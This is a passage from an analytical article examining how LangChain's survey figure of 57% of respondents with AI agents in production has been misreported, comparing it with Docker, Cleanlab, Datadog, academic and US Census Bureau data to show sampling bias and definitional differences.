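Respondents answered on behalf of their companies, but changing "respondents" to "companies" can still make a figure wrong, because several respondents may work for the same company. For example, if five people from one bank and one person from each of five start-ups answer, and only the bank has agents in production, half of the respondents will report having them, although only one of the six companies does.

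As with observability, LangChain was the first to blur the distinction between respondents and organisations. It wrote of "57% of respondents" but switched to "orgs" when it broke the figure down by company size. KDnuggets, a trade site for data scientists, followed the second wording and reported that 67% of organisations with over 10,000 employees had agents. That figure is based on about 120 people, who may have come from far fewer companies.

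KDnuggets also read the gap between observability (89%) and offline evaluation (52.4%) as a sign of a "ship and watch" mentality, in which teams fix errors after release instead of preventing them. Some teams surely work that way, but the gap is poor evidence of it because 43% of respondents had not shipped an agent. A better measure is the share of respondents with agents in production who did no evaluation, which was 22.8%.

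Alibaba's cloud division translated and reorganised the 2025 report for Chinese readers and compared it with its own white paper. *What Enterprises Are Learning from the State of Agent Engineering Report*, a condensed English version by Alibaba Cloud Native, keeps the 57% as a share of respondents. It also repeats the claim in LangChain's introduction that companies are no longer deciding whether to use agents, but how to use them. Elsewhere in its report, LangChain limits this claim to "most organizations", which fits the data better because about 12% of respondents had no agent in production and no concrete plans for one. Alibaba sells computing services that companies use to run agents, so it has much the same interest in that conclusion as LangChain.

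Academic use has been more careful. Pan and colleagues' review of earlier work has one sentence on the 2024 survey, describing it as a commercial survey of 1,300 professionals about motivations and challenges. They do not repeat its adoption rate there, and they present their own study as a different kind of evidence, with technical data from the people who build the systems.

### Figures that LangChain did not publish

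Some articles attribute findings to LangChain that its reports do not contain. Whatschat's anonymous article *LangChain Agents Go Mainstream* (May 2026) has "57% of Companies" in its headline and reports a rise from 22% in 2024, but LangChain had reported about 51% for that year. The wrong starting figure makes a six-point increase, which could have come from a different mix of respondents, look like a 35-point boom. In the 2024 report, 22% is the share of respondents who worked at companies with 100 to 2,000 people. It is unclear whether the error came from that figure.

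The same article states that 82% of production agents use ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and that 40% of small and medium businesses have an agent in production. Neither figure appears in LangChain's report, which states that 50% of respondents at companies with fewer than 100 people have agents in production. The article also dates the report to April 2026, about four months too late. At least one other website carries the article word for word, so finding the same figures there does not confirm them.

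In October 2026, *LangGraph Powers Graph-Based AI Agent Wins* (Cross, 2026) said LangChain's report had found that most teams with agents in production had adopted graph-based architectures. In this design, which LangGraph supports, developers represent the possible steps as points on a graph and define which steps can follow each one, including loops back to earlier steps. The report's text has no finding on graph-based architectures. The closest passage is the remark about write-in answers that mentioned custom agents built on LangChain and LangGraph. A team choosing a framework could easily take this claim as evidence that most of its peers had already chosen LangChain's approach.

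### Other counts of agents

Several other companies have published figures on agents, and each sells the kind of product its report recommends. Docker's report concludes that "containers", the isolated packages that its software creates, are the foundation for agents. Cleanlab makes software that detects unreliable AI answers, and its *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) urges engineering leaders to invest early in "reliability layers". Datadog sells monitoring software, and its *State of AI Engineering* links the growth of agent frameworks to a greater need for detailed monitoring data. LangChain also has a direct interest in its own usage figures, since its *State of AI 2024 Report* (2024) draws on activity in LangSmith and advertises that product.

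University researchers have less commercial interest in AI agents than vendors do. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Industry partly funded the work, but the researchers declare no competing interests.

| Source | Sample | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain survey, late 2025 | 1,340 people who chose to answer | An agent in production, as the respondent understood it | 57% |
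| Docker | 805 people with a say in IT purchases | An agent in production, with no formal definition | 60% |
| Cleanlab, August 2025 | 1,837 respondents | A live agent, past the pilot stage, with thousands of real interactions | 5% (95 people) |
| Datadog, early 2026 | Organisations that use Datadog | Software that includes an agent framework | almost 18% |
| LangSmith usage, 2024 | Organisations that use LangSmith | Activity recorded from LangGraph | 43% |
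| Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues | 12 companies, software development only | Agents with responsibility for at least a bounded task | 5 of 12 |

Docker's 60% gives only limited support to LangChain's 57%, because both samples probably overrepresent people whose workplaces have agents. Docker recruited its respondents differently, through a commercial online panel, but it accepted only people who said they could explain "agentic AI" to a colleague, and such people are more likely to work somewhere that has agents. It also excluded anyone who claimed to be able to explain "Greenfield as a Service", a term it had made up. Docker considers it "technically impossible and improper" to give a margin of error for such a survey.

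Docker's respondents also tended to work at larger companies. Only 1% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, compared with 49% of LangChain's. Reweighting LangChain's 2025 results to match Docker's mix of company sizes gives an adoption rate of about 64%, slightly higher than Docker's.

Docker describes adoption as "especially high" in four industries, but the rates for three of them (58% in financial services, 54% in technology and 50% in retail) are below its overall figure of 60%. It may have calculated the industry and overall rates from different groups of respondents. Docker also says that a third of the organisations with agents in production were still at an early stage, which would leave about 40% of all the organisations surveyed past that stage.

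Cleanlab's 5% comes from a much stricter definition, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If it did, ten of every eleven LangChain respondents with agents in production would fall short of Cleanlab's standard. Yet 43% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues served hundreds of users a day, and 26% served tens of thousands or more. An agent with 300 users a day would pass a few thousand interactions within weeks. Some of those agents were still pilots, which Cleanlab excluded, but Cleanlab probably also started with people less involved with agents than LangChain's respondents were. Cleanlab describes its methods for the 95 people it went on to study but doesn't say how it found the other 1,742.

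A low figure can also be good for business, because if few companies manage to get agents into production, a product that makes agents reliable has a large market. Cleanlab's chief executive, Curtis Northcutt, refers to "the five percent of companies with agents in production", mistakenly treating a share of respondents as a share of companies, as others did with LangChain's 57%.

### What the usage data add

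Datadog's figures come from its customers' software, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or definition of "production". Datadog checked whether the programs it monitored contained any of about 35 agent frameworks, including LangChain and LangGraph. The share of organisations using at least one rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later.

The use of a framework is only a rough sign of an agent, because counting frameworks would include a program that uses LangChain's package to make a single call to a model and miss an agent that a team wrote from scratch. Datadog also acknowledges that its results are biased because its customers take software infrastructure seriously and use cloud platforms more than most companies do.

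The growth is still worth comparing with LangChain's, because one kind of bias drops out of the comparison. The earlier formula for self-selection, with true share *p* and response ratio *r*, is equivalent to

reported odds = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The odds here are the share with agents divided by the share without. If *r* stays the same from one survey to the next, it cancels out, and the reported odds grow as fast as the true odds. LangChain's odds rose about 27%, from 51:49 to 57:43, while Datadog's more than doubled, from 9:91 to 18:82. Framework use may have grown faster than agent use, or Datadog's customers may have moved faster than other companies. LangChain's second survey may also have reached a less enthusiastic group than its first, in which case the rise from 51% to 57% understates the real growth.

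By December 2024, nine months after LangGraph's release, 43% of the organisations using LangSmith were sending it traces from LangGraph, according to LangSmith's usage data. The share of all traces that included a tool call had risen from 0.5% in 2023 to 21.9%. LangChain presents both figures as signs that agents were gaining ground. Most traces still included no tool call, however, which suggests that many of the early systems were simple.

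But the average trace had 7.7 steps and only 1.4 calls to a language model. An agent that looks at the result of one action before choosing the next needs at least two calls. If every trace included at least one call, at most 40% could have included two or more. Most traces therefore came from something simpler, such as a router that picks a path once or a program with a fixed order of steps.

The LangSmith data don't contradict the 51% in the 2024 survey. A company with one agent and twenty simpler programs would answer yes to LangChain's question, but most of the traces it sent to LangSmith would come from the simpler programs. LangSmith also records tests, so its data don't show how many agents are in production.

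### The same companies under two definitions

The interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues show how much an answer about agent adoption can depend on the definition of an agent. At seven of the twelve companies, the most advanced practice in regular use was an AI assistant that helped developers write, debug or explain code. Four companies had agents responsible for bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one ran a workflow in which several agents divided the work.

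Five of the twelve companies (42%) had agents in production, counting only agents with tasks of their own. But some of the assistants could carry out short sequences of actions when a developer asked them to. A respondent using a broader definition might count those as agents too, and the figure could then approach 100%.

At four of the companies, experiments had gone beyond what was in regular use. One, which worked under safety regulations, had built a group of agents that analyzed possible malfunctions and assessed their severity. It could not use the system regularly for safety work because that required documented limits on the system's behavior, which nobody could supply for software whose output varied from run to run. The company regularly used other agents for bounded tasks, so someone there could have answered yes to LangChain's question about production, but that answer would not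 have applied to its most ambitious system.

The sample of twelve companies is too small for its percentages to generalise much, and the researchers chose participants through professional networks that favoured people familiar with AI. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Even in this group, most of the twelve were still at the assistant stage.

### Why 57% cannot describe businesses in general

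The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any business function", so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18%, based on data from November 2025 to January 2026, a period that includes most of LangChain's fieldwork.

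A firm with a language-model agent in production uses AI, so the share of firms with such agents cannot be higher than the share using any AI. If 18% of firms used AI, then 57% of firms cannot have had agents in production.

A firm might answer no to the Census Bureau because its managers don't know what their staff are using. The working paper reports separately that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms. Some of these firms are also among the 18%, but even with no overlap, the two groups would add up to only 41%. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, which does not close the gap either.

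AI use has grown since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for early May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs's analysis of the same Census Bureau survey, which gives 25.0% in December. So a year after LangChain's survey, the share of American businesses using any AI was still less than half the share of LangChain's respondents who had reported having agents.

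Other surveys give much higher figures for AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figure of about 18% with two others from November 2025, the 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work and an estimate of 78% from a survey of senior leaders at US firms. These surveys sampled different groups, and the 41% is a share of individuals, not firms. The Census figure is the relevant one for a claim about "57% of companies" because its sample represents businesses, including the very small ones that make up most of the total.

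The Census figures also indicate how selective LangChain's sample must be. If its respondents had come from American firms at large, people at firms with agents would have to be at least six times as likely to answer as everyone else, even if every firm that used AI had an agent. If only half of those firms had one, the ratio would be about fourteen. The comparison is inexact because LangChain doesn't say which countries its respondents work in, but it would be surprising if businesses elsewhere were so far ahead of American ones.

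Technology firms make up most of LangChain's sample, and they use more AI than other firms. In May the rate of AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, compared with about 14% in retail. By December, according to Lichtenberg, it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Among measurements from the time of LangChain's survey, the closest to its 57% is in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which gives rates of 50% to 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But those rates cover any use of AI, even drafting an email, and about half of LangChain's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 100 people.

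The industry figures also suggest self-selection. In the Census data, businesses in the information sector are nearly three times as likely to use AI as those in retail, but in LangChain's 2024 survey, adoption of agents was about the same at technology companies as elsewhere. The most likely reason is that people at retailers or hospitals who answer a survey about agents are usually the ones building them. LangChain instead took the similarity as a sign that interest was spreading across industries.

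### People who already build agents

LangChain's survey is much more useful for learning what goes wrong with agents and how teams monitor them, because many of its respondents already work with agents. A random sample of businesses would reach too few such people. If 5% of businesses had agents, a random sample of 1,340 would contain only about 67 that did, whereas about 770 of LangChain's respondents said their companies had agents in production.

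Data collected in other ways support some of the answers from LangChain's respondents. More than two-thirds of them used OpenAI's models, and over three-quarters used more than one model. Datadog's records show a 63% share for OpenAI and more than 70% of organisations using at least three models. In LangChain's survey, 57% did not fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), and neither did 14 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. These similarities suggest that LangChain's respondents resemble other companies that build with language models, though they are very different from businesses as a whole.

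The surveys agree less on what holds agents back. LangChain's respondents named quality most often, while Docker's named security most often, at 40%, and quality is not among the five leading barriers in Docker's report. Docker's respondents had a say in buying software and mostly worked at companies with 500 to 5,000 people, and Docker sells a way to isolate agents. LangChain's respondents were more often at small firms, and LangChain sells tools for testing quality. The surveys may also have offered different lists of answers. LangChain's ranking is probably more useful to a start-up building its first agent, and Docker's is probably more useful to the IT department of a mid-sized insurer.
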